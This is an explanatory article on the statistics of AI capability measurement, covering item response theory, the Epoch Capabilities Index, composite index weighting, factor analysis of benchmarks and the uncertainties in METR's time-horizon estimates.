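Whether A should get the higher number depends on where the discriminations came from. Evaluators estimate them from a group of systems, and an item has a high discrimination if the systems that solve it also tend to do well on the other items. A's higher number therefore means that its successes resemble those of the strong systems in that group.

The measurement model also fits A's results in the example poorly. An ability of 0.45 predicts that A will solve about 28 of the 50 weakly discriminating items, but it solved 10. If the equation were right, expected accuracy on a given set of items would rise with ability, so two systems with the same long-run accuracy on those items would have the same ability. If their estimated abilities still differ greatly after many runs, that suggests the items test more than one skill.

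### Four measurement models and seven systems

Jo and Wilson fitted four measurement models to results from seven small open systems in the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The systems answered eight sets of questions, four on elementary language tasks such as finding a rhyme and four from BIG-Bench Hard. Each question had 20 rewordings.

| Measurement model | What a higher number means |
|---|---|
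| Classical test theory | A larger share of correct answers |
| Item response theory | Higher ability, given the difficulty and discrimination of the items |
| Cognitive diagnostic model | Better mastery of a named skill, when a task requires all of its listed skills |
| Bayesian network skill model | Better mastery of a named skill, when some skills also depend on others |

Average scores and single ability estimates mostly ranked the systems in the same order. Item response theory separated some systems that the averages could not, and did so with fewer questions by selecting the most informative ones for each system. It also changed the size of some leads. One Qwen system came first under both models on a task about whether words belong to a category, but its lead in estimated ability was much larger because it did well on the harder questions. The same system was equally accurate on a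 sarcasm task, but its estimated ability there was lower because the questions were easier.

"Harder" here means harder for these seven systems. Seven systems provide little data for estimating the two adjustable numbers in each item's curve, so the larger separation may partly reflect the curve's assumed shape.

The two skill models gave different scores for social reasoning. When a system did badly at recommending films, the cognitive diagnostic model could explain the failure only by lowering the system's social reasoning score. The Bayesian network included an extra skill, world knowledge, which was required for both film recommendation and a task about causes. It attributed many of the failures to a lack of world knowledge and gave much higher scores for social reasoning. The sarcasm results supported these higher scores.

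The systems' answers were the same in both analyses, and the experiment had no independent measure of social reasoning to decide between them. An evaluator who publishes a skill profile therefore has to defend the assumed links between tasks and skills. In their Evaluation Card, a form for documenting such choices, Jo and Wilson ask for results under other plausible models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

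Item-level results are often unavailable, and few systems have taken all the same benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) deals with both problems by applying an equation like that of item response theory to whole benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, uses

score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each system has one capability number, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The fitting procedure finds the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the published ones. The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible system-benchmark pairs. Systems with scores on several benchmarks link those benchmarks, so the index can compare two systems with no benchmark in common.

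The paper estimates a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 2.51 for o3, both at high reasoning effort. On an invented benchmark with slope 2 and difficulty 2.0, the predictions are

σ(2 × 0.65) = 79% and σ(2 × 0.51) = 73%

On a benchmark of difficulty 0 with the same slope, both systems would score above 99%. On one of difficulty 4.0, they would score about 6% and 5%. The capability gap is the same in all three cases, but only the middle benchmark shows it clearly.

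A benchmark also gives a poor estimate of capability when scores are near the top or bottom of its range. If GPT-5 scored 1 point lower than predicted on the benchmark of difficulty 2.0, the capability implied by that score alone would be 0.03 lower. On the benchmark of difficulty 0, it would be 0.56 lower. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a forum post that uses a deliberately simple model of the published index, reaches a similar result for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. A score of 50% places a system on the index to within about 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within about 4.

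An index value is hard to interpret without the curves that connect it to scores. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 mini at medium effort has an index value of 141.96, and it scored 78% on a mock version of a school mathematics competition and 19% on FrontierMath. Those two scores are more useful than the index value to a reader who wants to know what the system can do.

### Where one number misses

Epoch adopted a single capability for simplicity, and the paper includes checks on how much this leaves out. The single-capability model's predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The index also correlated with the logarithm of METR's time horizons, which were not used to build it, with an R² of 0.85. The median R² for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 0.62.

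Some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Claude systems scored higher than their capabilities predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests image interpretation, several Claude systems scored lower than predicted and Gemini systems scored higher. The paper treats this as weak evidence that Anthropic had concentrated on coding and Google DeepMind on work with images.

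The caution is justified because many of the scores came from outside sources that used different harnesses for different systems. A harness that happened to suit Claude would produce the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified. But a separate analysis by Burnham (2025), which the paper cites, also found the pattern across many benchmarks, using largely the same data. Of the two main dimensions it identified, one was close to general capability, and the other, which Burnham named "Claudiness", combined strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Harness problems on several benchmarks are unlikely to all favour the same developer in coding and penalise it elsewhere.

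For a buyer, where a system scores above or below its predicted scores can matter more than its overall index. Two systems with the same capability index would have the same predicted score on every benchmark, yet one might be clearly better at repairing software and the other at reading maps. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for software engineering and mathematics alongside its general index, which draws on 41 benchmarks.

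### How certain an index value is

The paper's error bars on capability show how sharply the data determine each value. To draw them, the researchers moved one system's capability away from its best-fit value until the fitting loss, which measures total prediction error, had risen by 5%. That threshold isn't based on how often such an interval would contain the true value, so the bars are not confidence intervals.

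The 5% threshold is arbitrary, as a rough calculation shows. The model has about 250 adjustable numbers. If the errors in the 1,324 scores were independent and equally large, a 95% interval for one capability would end where the loss had risen by about 0.4%, so the 5% bars are wide by that standard. But scores from the same harness or developer probably share errors, which would require wider intervals than this calculation gives.

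Epoch AI now publishes a 90% interval for each system. The intervals differ greatly in width:

| System | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| Qwen3-Max | 143.8 | 140.5 to 157.8 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no uncertainty intervals because Epoch sets the scale by fixing them at 150 and 130. Every other score is relative to those two, and its uncertainty tends to grow with distance from them. GPT-5.1 is close to one of the fixed points and has a narrow interval, while StableLM, a weak system from 2023, is far below both.

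The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, but as with benchmark scores, overlap is a poor test of whether two systems differ. Some errors, such as a wrong estimate of how difficult the hardest benchmarks are, affect both systems and cancel when the evaluator compares them. Even if the two systems' errors had a correlation of 0.8, the 90% margin on the difference would be about 2 points. The gap is only 0.8 points, so the evaluator cannot tell from the index which system is more capable.

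### Who chooses the weights

The Epoch index weights its benchmarks unequally, even though it has no table of weights. Benchmarks with steep slopes and scores in the middle of their range have the most influence on a system's estimated capability. The weights therefore change as systems improve, and a saturated benchmark gradually loses its influence. The choice of benchmarks still affects the result, since splitting one benchmark in two roughly doubles its weight. When Epoch launched the index, it planned to let users choose their own subset of benchmarks and see how the values changed.

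Publishers of other composite indices set the weights by hand. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of a widely used index, which combines nine evaluations. Knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge each count for 25%. These weights reflect a judgment about what matters, and different weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose one system leads another by 6 points in coding, trails by 4 in general knowledge and ties elsewhere. With equal weights it leads by 0.5 points overall. If coding counted for 15% and general knowledge for 35%, it would trail by 0.5.

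The category weights also hide large differences in how much each item counts. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks and HLE-Diamond, a set of academic questions, has 1,000, but each benchmark counts for 10% of the index. One Terminal-Bench task therefore has about 15 times the weight of one HLE-Diamond question. Four evaluations with a total of 308 items make up half of the index.

Those numbers imply that, if the items are independent, the eight evaluations scored directly on their tasks give the index a standard error of at most about 1.5 points for generalized accuracy. Nearly all of that error comes from those 308 items. A comparison of two systems on the same items would usually have a smaller standard error.

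The ninth evaluation, AA-Briefcase, tests long office projects and produces an Elo rating, a score based largely on head-to-head comparisons. To combine it with percentages, Artificial Analysis subtracts 500 from the rating, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The evaluation has a 15% weight, so a lead of 100 Elo points adds 0.75 points to the index. If the divisor were 1,000, the same lead would add 1.5 points, even though the systems' work and the judges' preferences would be unchanged. The choice of scale therefore acts as a second weight, which a reader could miss in a table of percentages.

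### Counting the dimensions in a set of benchmarks

Factor analysis is the usual way to test whether one number can summarise several benchmarks. It explains the correlations between benchmark scores by a smaller number of unobserved factors. For a standardised score z on benchmark j, the equation with three factors is

zⱼ = λⱼ₁f₁ + λⱼ₂f₂ + λⱼ₃f₃ + εⱼ

The factors f vary between systems. The loadings λ describe how strongly each benchmark depends on each factor, and ε is the part of each benchmark's score that it does not share with the others. If one factor accounts for nearly all the correlation between benchmarks, a single number keeps nearly all of what they have in common.

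Zhu applied this method to the Artificial Analysis leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Four of the twelve benchmarks imitate paid work, and Zhu calls these economic benchmarks. They include GDPval, which compares the quality of professional documents and other work, and a test of banking workflows. The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and instruction following.

The leaderboard listed 548 configurations, each a trained network at one reasoning setting. Of these, 421 had enough benchmark scores to meet a rule Zhu had set beforehand, but only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks. The main tests use those 96, so their results describe the systems someone had chosen to run on the newer economic benchmarks.

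Zhu used parallel analysis to decide how many factors to keep. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation between systems the factor captures. With twelve standardised benchmarks, the eigenvalues add up to 12. Parallel analysis keeps a factor only if its eigenvalue is larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from random data of the same size. The first eigenvalue was 9.53, above its threshold of 1.79, but the second was 0.91, below its threshold of 1.57. The test therefore retained one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a separate one.

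These eigenvalues are strong evidence for a dominant general dimension and weaker evidence against a second one. The first dimension accounts for 9.53 of the total variance of 12, which leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. The second accounts for 0.91, or 37% of the remainder. With so little variance left, the threshold of 1.57 is very hard to reach, so a useful second skill could fail the test. However, the 0.91 could also come mostly from one unusual benchmark.

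Zhu also explored a three-factor model, although none of the retention rules selected three factors. After adjustment for release date, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same factor. Calling this factor an "economic" ability would claim more than the data support. A knowledge test that penalises invented answers loaded on it at 0.69, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, and the factor correlated at 0.67 with one of the other two factors.

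### A prediction test gives a different answer

A second dimension may still help predict results even if it is too small to pass a structural test. Zhu tested this by predicting each economic benchmark from the other eleven, comparing a single number, the plain average of those eleven, with three factors. Zhu re-estimated the factors for each split of the data so that the configurations being predicted had no influence on them.

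With ridge regression, a linear method that discourages large coefficients, the average explained 77.1% of the variation in economic scores and the three factors explained 80.8%. This gain is the same result as the 0.037 reduction in mean squared error mentioned earlier. The gain was almost the same when Zhu kept only one configuration of each network, so it did not come from counting near-duplicates as separate systems. Using two, four or five factors also improved on the average.

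With methods based on decision trees, using three factors instead increased the error, by 0.23 with random forests and by 0.18 with gradient boosting. These increases were several times the improvement under ridge regression. The tree methods were less accurate overall, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. But the analysis plan had not specified which method would decide the question, so the choice of ridge regression came later.

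The improvement is also weak evidence about economic work in particular. The three factors helped slightly more with the eight other benchmarks, reducing the error by 0.048 on average. When Zhu predicted one economic benchmark, he still used the other three as inputs. Leaving out all four together would test whether they measure something that academic benchmarks miss, but Zhu did not do this.

Structural tests on other data have found very different numbers of factors. According to Zhu, Kearns (2026) found a single factor on an older leaderboard of open systems, accounting for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared. Much of this factor followed system size, and removing the effect predicted from size lowered the average correlation between items from 0.64 to 0.48. On Zhu's leaderboard, where developers mostly keep sizes secret, the dominant factor followed release date. Removing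 the effect of date lowered the factor's share of common variance by 14.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7.

Zhu also cites Burnell and colleagues (2023), who found three factors in 29 systems and 27 tasks, and Maimon and colleagues (2026), who found eight in 60 systems and 44 benchmarks. These results may be compatible. Analysts can find a dimension only if several benchmarks depend on it, so a set of 44 benchmarks can reveal skills that a set of 12 does not test.

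The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Maimon and colleagues used Kaiser's rule, which keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, together with a threshold for the variance explained. In purely random data for 60 systems and 44 benchmarks, about 18 eigenvalues would exceed 1. A strong general factor would lower that count because it leaves less variation for the others, but the rule is still lenient for a sample of this size. Some of the eight factors may not reappear with new systems.

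### Decisions that one number can support

How well one number describes a set of systems depends strongly on how widely their general capability varies. Suppose scores depend on general capability and a separate coding skill. Among all the systems of the past three years, general capability has a standard deviation of 10 points and coding skill one of 3, so general capability accounts for 92% of the variance. Among the leading systems of a single month, general capability might vary by only 2 points while coding skill still varies by 3. General capability would then account for only 31% of the variance, so a general index would not capture most of the difference between the systems a buyer is considering.

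A single index is well suited to measuring a broad trend. On Epoch AI's scale, the best system rose from 136.6 in September 2024 to 162.5 in June 2026, an increase of about 26 points, or about eight times the margin of error on the later value. Errors of a few points, or moderate differences between coding and mathematics, could not account for a rise that large. However, the index measures only benchmark performance, so even a precise index would not show whether benchmarks have become less representative of real work.

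Detecting a change in the speed of progress is harder. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a method for finding sudden accelerations on simulated data. When capabilities started to grow twice as fast, the method usually detected the change within two or three months. But when there was no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it found that capabilities had been growing almost twice as fast since about April 2024. Because the method produces so many false alarms, that finding needs support from other evidence. METR's time horizons showed a similar change in 2024, but the two measures overlap in the systems and skills they cover, so they are not fully independent.

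A decision about one task needs a direct test of that task. In Zhu's data, the average of the other benchmarks predicted economic scores with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the errors are roughly normal, a system predicted to score at the average could plausibly have an actual score anywhere from the 18th to the 82nd percentile. Using three factors instead of one number narrows that range only to between the 20th and the 80th, so running the missing benchmark helps much more than adding factors.

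A general index can be especially misleading about a specific hazard, because it lets strength in one skill make up for weakness in another, while a dangerous task may require several skills at once. Suppose an attack has three stages that require different skills, and success at each stage is independent of the others. A system with success rates of 90%, 90% and 20% completes the attack 16% of the time. Another with 67% at every stage completes it 30% of the time, although both systems average about 67%. If a later version of the first system improved only at the third stage, from 20% to 80%, its average would rise by 20 points, but its chance of completing the attack would quadruple to 65%.

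A profile of the three skills would identify the weak stage and suggest what to watch in the next version. It would still depend on the stages being independent and on the evaluator having listed all the necessary skills. Testing the whole task, as the AI Security Institute does with simulated attacks on corporate networks, requires neither assumption, though ten attempts leave a wide uncertainty interval. A regulator could reasonably use a general index to decide which new systems to test first, as long as a low score did not exempt a system from testing if its developers had trained it heavily in the hazardous skill.

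## A worked case: METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon also describes each system with one number, but it measures capability in hours of skilled human work. The usual figure is the 50% horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the system has an even chance of completing. The system usually works several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work alone.

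### From runs to hours

The suite that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228 tasks, grouped by similarity into about 80 families. Most tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can grade them. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each system usually attempts each task six to eight times, and every attempt counts as a pass or a fail.

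METR measures a task's length by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs 2 hours and another needs 8, the recorded length is √(2 × 8), or 4 hours, while the ordinary average would be 5. A main author of the original paper estimates that ordinary averages would make the recorded lengths about 25% longer. The professionals are new to each task, so its recorded length is closer to the time a new employee would need than to the time an experienced colleague would. If METR has no successful timed attempt, a researcher estimates the length. Of the 31 tasks that take 8 hours or more, only 5 have measured human times.

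METR then fits a curve to each system's results:

probability of success = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the system's 50% horizon and β is the slope, or how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The equation resembles item response theory, with ln h as the ability and ln t as the difficulty. But the difficulty is based on how long humans take instead of on the systems' results, and the slope belongs to the system instead of the item. With h = 12 hours and β = 0.6, the chance of success is 82% on a one-hour task and 40% on a 24-hour task.

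Rearranging the equation gives the length at which the chance of success is 80%:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 1/4 is the ratio of failures to successes at an 80% success rate. A system with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of about 71 minutes if β is 0.6, and 3 hours if β is 1.

Because both horizons come from the same two numbers, better performance on long tasks can lower the 80% horizon. Suppose a system solves more of the longest tasks, and the best fit moves from h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 to h = 16 hours and β = 0.5. Its 80% horizon drops from 71 minutes to 60, even if it does as well as before on every short task.

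METR chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. It gives each task a weight of 1/√(family size), so a family of 16 tasks has a total weight of 4 and a family of one task has a weight of 1. This is a compromise between counting all tasks equally and counting all families equally. METR found that dropping the weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

A model can consistently succeed on some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and consistently fail on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

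### What the interval covers

METR calculates its 95% intervals with a three-level bootstrap. It samples task families from the suite at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It samples tasks within each chosen family in the same way, and then samples runs within each task. It fits a new curve to the resampled data to get a horizon, and repeats the process many times. The interval is the middle 95% of these horizons.

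Each task family is missing from about 37% of the resamples, so the interval includes the uncertainty about which tasks ended up in the suite, as an interval for generalized accuracy does. Drawing whole families also accounts for the similarity of tasks within a family.

METR's intervals often extend by a factor of about two in each direction. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic system from February 2026, is wider. The best estimate is 11 hours 59 minutes, and *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally.

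When METR revised its suite in January 2026, it kept 155 of the 170 old tasks, some in altered form, and added 73. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, within its old interval of 68 to 281. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, just outside its old interval of 4.0 to 16.1. The estimates changed this much even though the two suites share most of their tasks, which suggests that the intervals need to be wide.

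METR also changed its harness at the same time, but this seems to have mattered less. On the old tasks, the change lowered GPT-4o's horizon from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 122 to 164 minutes. On the new tasks, each of three systems had almost the same horizon in both harnesses.

As with benchmark scores, comparing two systems on the same tasks is somewhat more precise than comparing their separate intervals. METR's bootstrap treats each system separately, so it doesn't use the fact that the tasks are shared. An evaluator who wants an interval for the ratio of two horizons should apply the same resampled families and tasks to both systems. Even so, according to METR's list of limitations, there is little point in asking whether a system is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

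The interval also applies only to tasks like those in the suite. In a follow-up study, METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires using a computer by looking at the screen.

### How large the other errors are

Every resample uses the same type of curve and the same recorded task lengths, so the bootstrap can't reveal errors in either. METR published an analysis of such errors in March 2026, focusing on Opus 4.6, which had the longest horizon at the time.

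| Source of error | 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 | Included in the 95% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Selection of tasks | 5.3 to 66 hours | Yes |
| Noise in task lengths | About 7.6 hours after a very uncertain correction | No |
| Public tasks | 7.2 hours without them | Partly |
| Shape of the curve | About 8 to 12 hours | No |
| Regularization mistake, since corrected | 14.5 hours before the correction | No |

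METR considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, and the table supports that view. But the errors in the other four rows are nearly all in the same direction. Most of the reasonable changes METR tried shorten the 50% horizons of recent systems, so 12 hours is probably too high for Opus 4.6, even though most of the alternative estimates lie inside the interval.

### Why removing failures can shorten the horizon

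As an experiment, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every run on tasks shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon rose from about 70 minutes to just over 2 hours.

The cause is the shape of the logistic curve, which predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, although real systems occasionally fail them. The fitting procedure penalises each result by the negative logarithm of its predicted probability. A failure with a predicted probability of 50% adds 0.7 to the total penalty, while one with a predicted probability of 0.1% adds 6.9. A few failures on trivial tasks can therefore flatten the fitted curve, because a flatter curve gives those failures a higher probability.

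A flatter curve also takes longer to fall to 50%. METR's figures imply a slope of about 0.6 for the real data and about 0.92 for the altered data, which gives these predictions:

| Task length | Real data (h = 12 hours, β = 0.6) | Altered data (h = 9 hours, β = 0.92) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 80% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 63% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
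| 30 hours | 37% | 25% |

The curves agree for tasks of about five hours and diverge for shorter and longer ones. Changing the results on tasks of a few minutes tilted the curve and moved its prediction for 12-hour tasks by 7 points. More data on long tasks would constrain the right-hand end of the curve, but the suite has few tasks of that length and none over 30 hours. This experiment shortened the horizon substantially only for Opus 4.6, the system closest to the end of the suite.

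The regularization mistake tilted the curves in the same way. Regularization penalizes extreme parameter values in a fitted model. Until 3 March 2026, METR's software included a penalty proportional to β², which pulled every slope towards zero and made every curve a little too flat. METR first published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, and the correction lowered it to 12. Among recent systems, the correction lowered 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the mistake had inflated them by up to 25%.

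The mistake tended to make the horizon too short for weak systems. Most tasks in the suite are longer than a weak system's horizon, so the data mainly constrain its curve where success is below 50%. Flattening the curve around a point in that range moves the 50% crossing towards shorter tasks. The mistake therefore exaggerated the gap between old and new systems. The bootstrap intervals could not reveal this, because every resample used the same faulty fit.

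METR also tried about ten other ways of relating success to task length. One method multiplied every predicted success rate by 0.995, to allow for occasional failures on trivial tasks. Others used curves that approach 100% more slowly, gave all systems the same slope, or drew a smooth line through the results without assuming any particular equation. For Opus 4.6, the resulting 50% horizons differed by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizons by a factor of 2. Other systems' horizons generally varied less. This variation, called specification uncertainty, is considerably smaller here than the uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

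### A few public tasks

About 15% of the tasks are public, so a developer could have trained a system on them, deliberately or by accident. METR therefore recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5 to 10%, in either direction, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

The drop came almost entirely from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs, and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. Either training on the answers or a real improvement at this type of work would explain the jump. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorised information about the RE-Bench tasks. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks that, like these, involve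 making a program run faster or a model perform better.

METR thinks the high scores are probably genuine. If so, the private-only figure is an estimate for a different mix of tasks, with less optimisation work, rather than a correction of the 12-hour figure. New private tasks of the same kind would help distinguish the two explanations. Under either explanation, a handful of tasks can move a leading system's horizon by several hours.

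### Errors in the recorded lengths

The curve treats each task's recorded length as exact, but METR estimates that only about 80% of individual human attempts come within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' estimates come within a factor of 4.

These errors don't simply cancel. Suppose ten tasks would each take a typical professional 4 hours, but their recorded lengths range from 90 minutes to 12 hours. A system will do about equally well on all ten, so its success rate won't fall as recorded length rises, which makes the fitted curve too flat. The system also gets credit for solving a "12-hour" task that really takes 4. The longest recorded lengths are especially likely to be overestimates, because a task often ranks among the longest partly because its length was overestimated. Noise in the lengths therefore tends to raise the 50% horizons of the strongest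 systems and to lower 80% horizons generally.

METR can't remove the noise, but it can add more and observe the effect. This method, called SIMEX for "simulate and extrapolate", has three steps:

1. Estimate how much noise the recorded lengths already contain, by comparing several people's times for the same task and by comparing researchers' estimates with measured times.
2. Multiply the recorded lengths by random factors to add a known amount of extra noise, and fit the curve again. METR did this 200 times at each noise level.
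3. Fit a trend to the horizons as the noise increases, and extend it backwards to the point where the noise would be zero.

If λ is the extra noise as a multiple of the variance already present, METR's results for Opus 4.6 correspond roughly to

horizon = 12 hours × e^(0.45λ)

Adding as much noise as the data already contain (λ = 1) raises the horizon by a factor of about 1.57 on this trend. Removing the existing noise (λ = −1) divides it by 1.57, which gives METR's corrected estimate of 7 hours 38 minutes.

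The correction is very uncertain. At λ = 1, the middle 95% of the simulated horizons ran from no increase to a 150% increase. Dividing 12 hours by 2.5 and by 1 gives a range of 4.8 to 12 hours, which matches METR's statement that it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. The method also assumes that the trend continues below the noise level of the real data, where no simulation can test it.

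SIMEX also does not correct an error that all the long tasks share. The lengths of 26 of the 31 longest tasks are estimates, and researchers may systematically overestimate how long such tasks take. As a simple check, METR reduced every length above 8 hours to 8 hours. The 50% horizons of recent systems fell by only 10 to 15%, and some stayed above 8 hours. Large overestimates of the longest tasks are therefore not the main reason for the high horizon estimates, though the check would miss a 2-hour task recorded as taking 6 hours.

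METR's combined results for Opus 4.6 show that the effect of correcting for noise overlaps with the effect of the choice of curve. The uncorrected figures here are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Curve | Uncorrected | Corrected for noise | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 12.0 hours | 7.6 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Logistic with a 99.5% ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.1 hours | 5.2 hours |
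| Weibull (a curve from survival analysis) | 11.2 hours | 6.8 hours | 5.2 hours |
| Logistic with one slope for all systems | 8.4 hours | 7.9 hours | 5.6 hours |

Before the correction, the highest of these estimates is 43% above the lowest. Afterwards the difference is about 15%. Some of the apparent disagreement between curves therefore came from their different sensitivity to noise, so an evaluator who subtracted the full effects of both noise and curve choice would count part of the same error twice.

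The estimate in the last column is near the bottom of the 95% interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. It combines two choices that METR regards as reasonable, and it still depends on the assumption that the selection of tasks is representative. An interval that included all these uncertainties would probably extend well below 5 hours.

### The dispute over the 80% horizon

Someone who wants to delegate work may care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% one. In February 2026, a Bayesian reanalysis of METR's data pointed out that "80% success on one-hour tasks" can mean an 80% chance of success either on a one-hour task of typical difficulty or on a one-hour task chosen at random.

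The two differ because tasks that take people equally long can vary greatly in difficulty for an AI system. Suppose a system succeeds 98% of the time on the easier half of tasks of a given length and 62% of the time on the harder half. Its chance of success is 80% on a randomly chosen task, but 90% on a task halfway between the two groups in log-odds. The difference disappears at 50% if the difficulties are symmetrical. For example, success rates of 88% and 12% average to 50%, and their log-odds midpoint is also 50%.

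The reanalysis used an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on its length plus a random amount. It estimated that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as difficult as an average task 4.7 times as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about 21 minutes for a typical task and 0.8 minutes for a randomly chosen one, while METR's own estimate was about 15 minutes. For the leading system at the time, the random-task horizon was about 6 minutes. The reanalysis argued that the random-task horizon is the one that matters in practice and that METR's method was closer to measuring the typical-task horizon.

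METR's researchers agreed that the random-task definition is the right one, but replied that their curve already comes close to it. METR fits the curve to all runs on all tasks, easy and hard. When tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty, the success rate falls more gradually as length increases, so the fitted curve is flatter. In the reply's comparison for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, the typical-task horizon was about 110 minutes, METR's was 42 minutes and the random-task horizon was 5 minutes. The reanalysis's author then withdrew the claim that METR measures the typical case, but doubted that METR's figure matches either definition.

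A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian model, also using the random-task definition. Its 80% horizons for recent systems were about twice as long as METR's, whereas the reanalysis had produced shorter ones. The statistician suggested that the models' different treatment of task lengths might explain the disagreement. The reanalysis treats researchers' estimates of length as exact, so an error in an estimate looks like unusual difficulty and increases the apparent variation between tasks. The statistician's model handled tasks with estimated lengths separately and calculated the horizons using only tasks with measured human times. The person who did the reanalysis accepted this explanation as plausible.

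METR's side has the better case on the definition. A rough calculation suggests that the spread in difficulty can't explain the lowest figures by itself. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon is an hour and its typical-task 80% horizon is 21 minutes, a 4.7-fold spread would put the random-task horizon at about 11 minutes, much closer to METR's 15 minutes than to 0.8. The reanalysis also lets some tasks separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply than other tasks do, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

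METR's number is still imprecise. In its March analysis, fitting other reasonable curves raised the 80% horizons of recent systems by up to 100%, and correcting for noise in task lengths raised them by perhaps another 20%. These results suggest the published values are more likely too low than too high. For Opus 4.6, the published 80% horizon of about 70 minutes could easily be 2 hours under another defensible analysis.

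This suite cannot be used to measure horizons for much higher success rates. METR's list of limitations estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Faulty tasks would also have to make up much less than 1% of the total, or the estimated 99% horizon could be zero for every system.

### Near the longest tasks

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR needs both tasks a system can solve and tasks it can't to bracket the system's ability. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to set an upper limit. Some bootstrap resamples include few of the long tasks it failed, and in those resamples the fitted curve crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. The interval therefore extends much further above 12 hours than below it.

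Small errors in the success rate also become large errors in the horizon when the slope is low. A system that succeeds on half its runs at 16-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. With a slope of 0.6, if the measured rate were 60% because the suite happened to contain some easier tasks, the estimated horizon would about double, to 31 hours. At 40%, it would fall by about half, to 8 hours. With a slope of 1, the same errors would give 24 and 11 hours.

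In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours and a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. It also added a notice that it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. "At least" reflects this limit of the task suite and is not a statistical lower bound, since the interval starts well below 16 hours. A much stronger system might have received a similar label.

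Marcus argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the suite is exhausted only at the arbitrary level of 50% success, with plenty of room left at 80% or 95%. He is right that a system can have a 50% horizon near the end of the suite and still fail many shorter tasks. Its 80% horizon then falls among lengths where METR has more tasks, and could remain informative for longer. But METR calculates that horizon from the same two-parameter curve as the 50% horizon, so poor data on long tasks affects it as well. Making use of the higher success levels would require a curve that can fit the upper part of the success range separately, and even that would not establish how far the system's 50% horizon extends.

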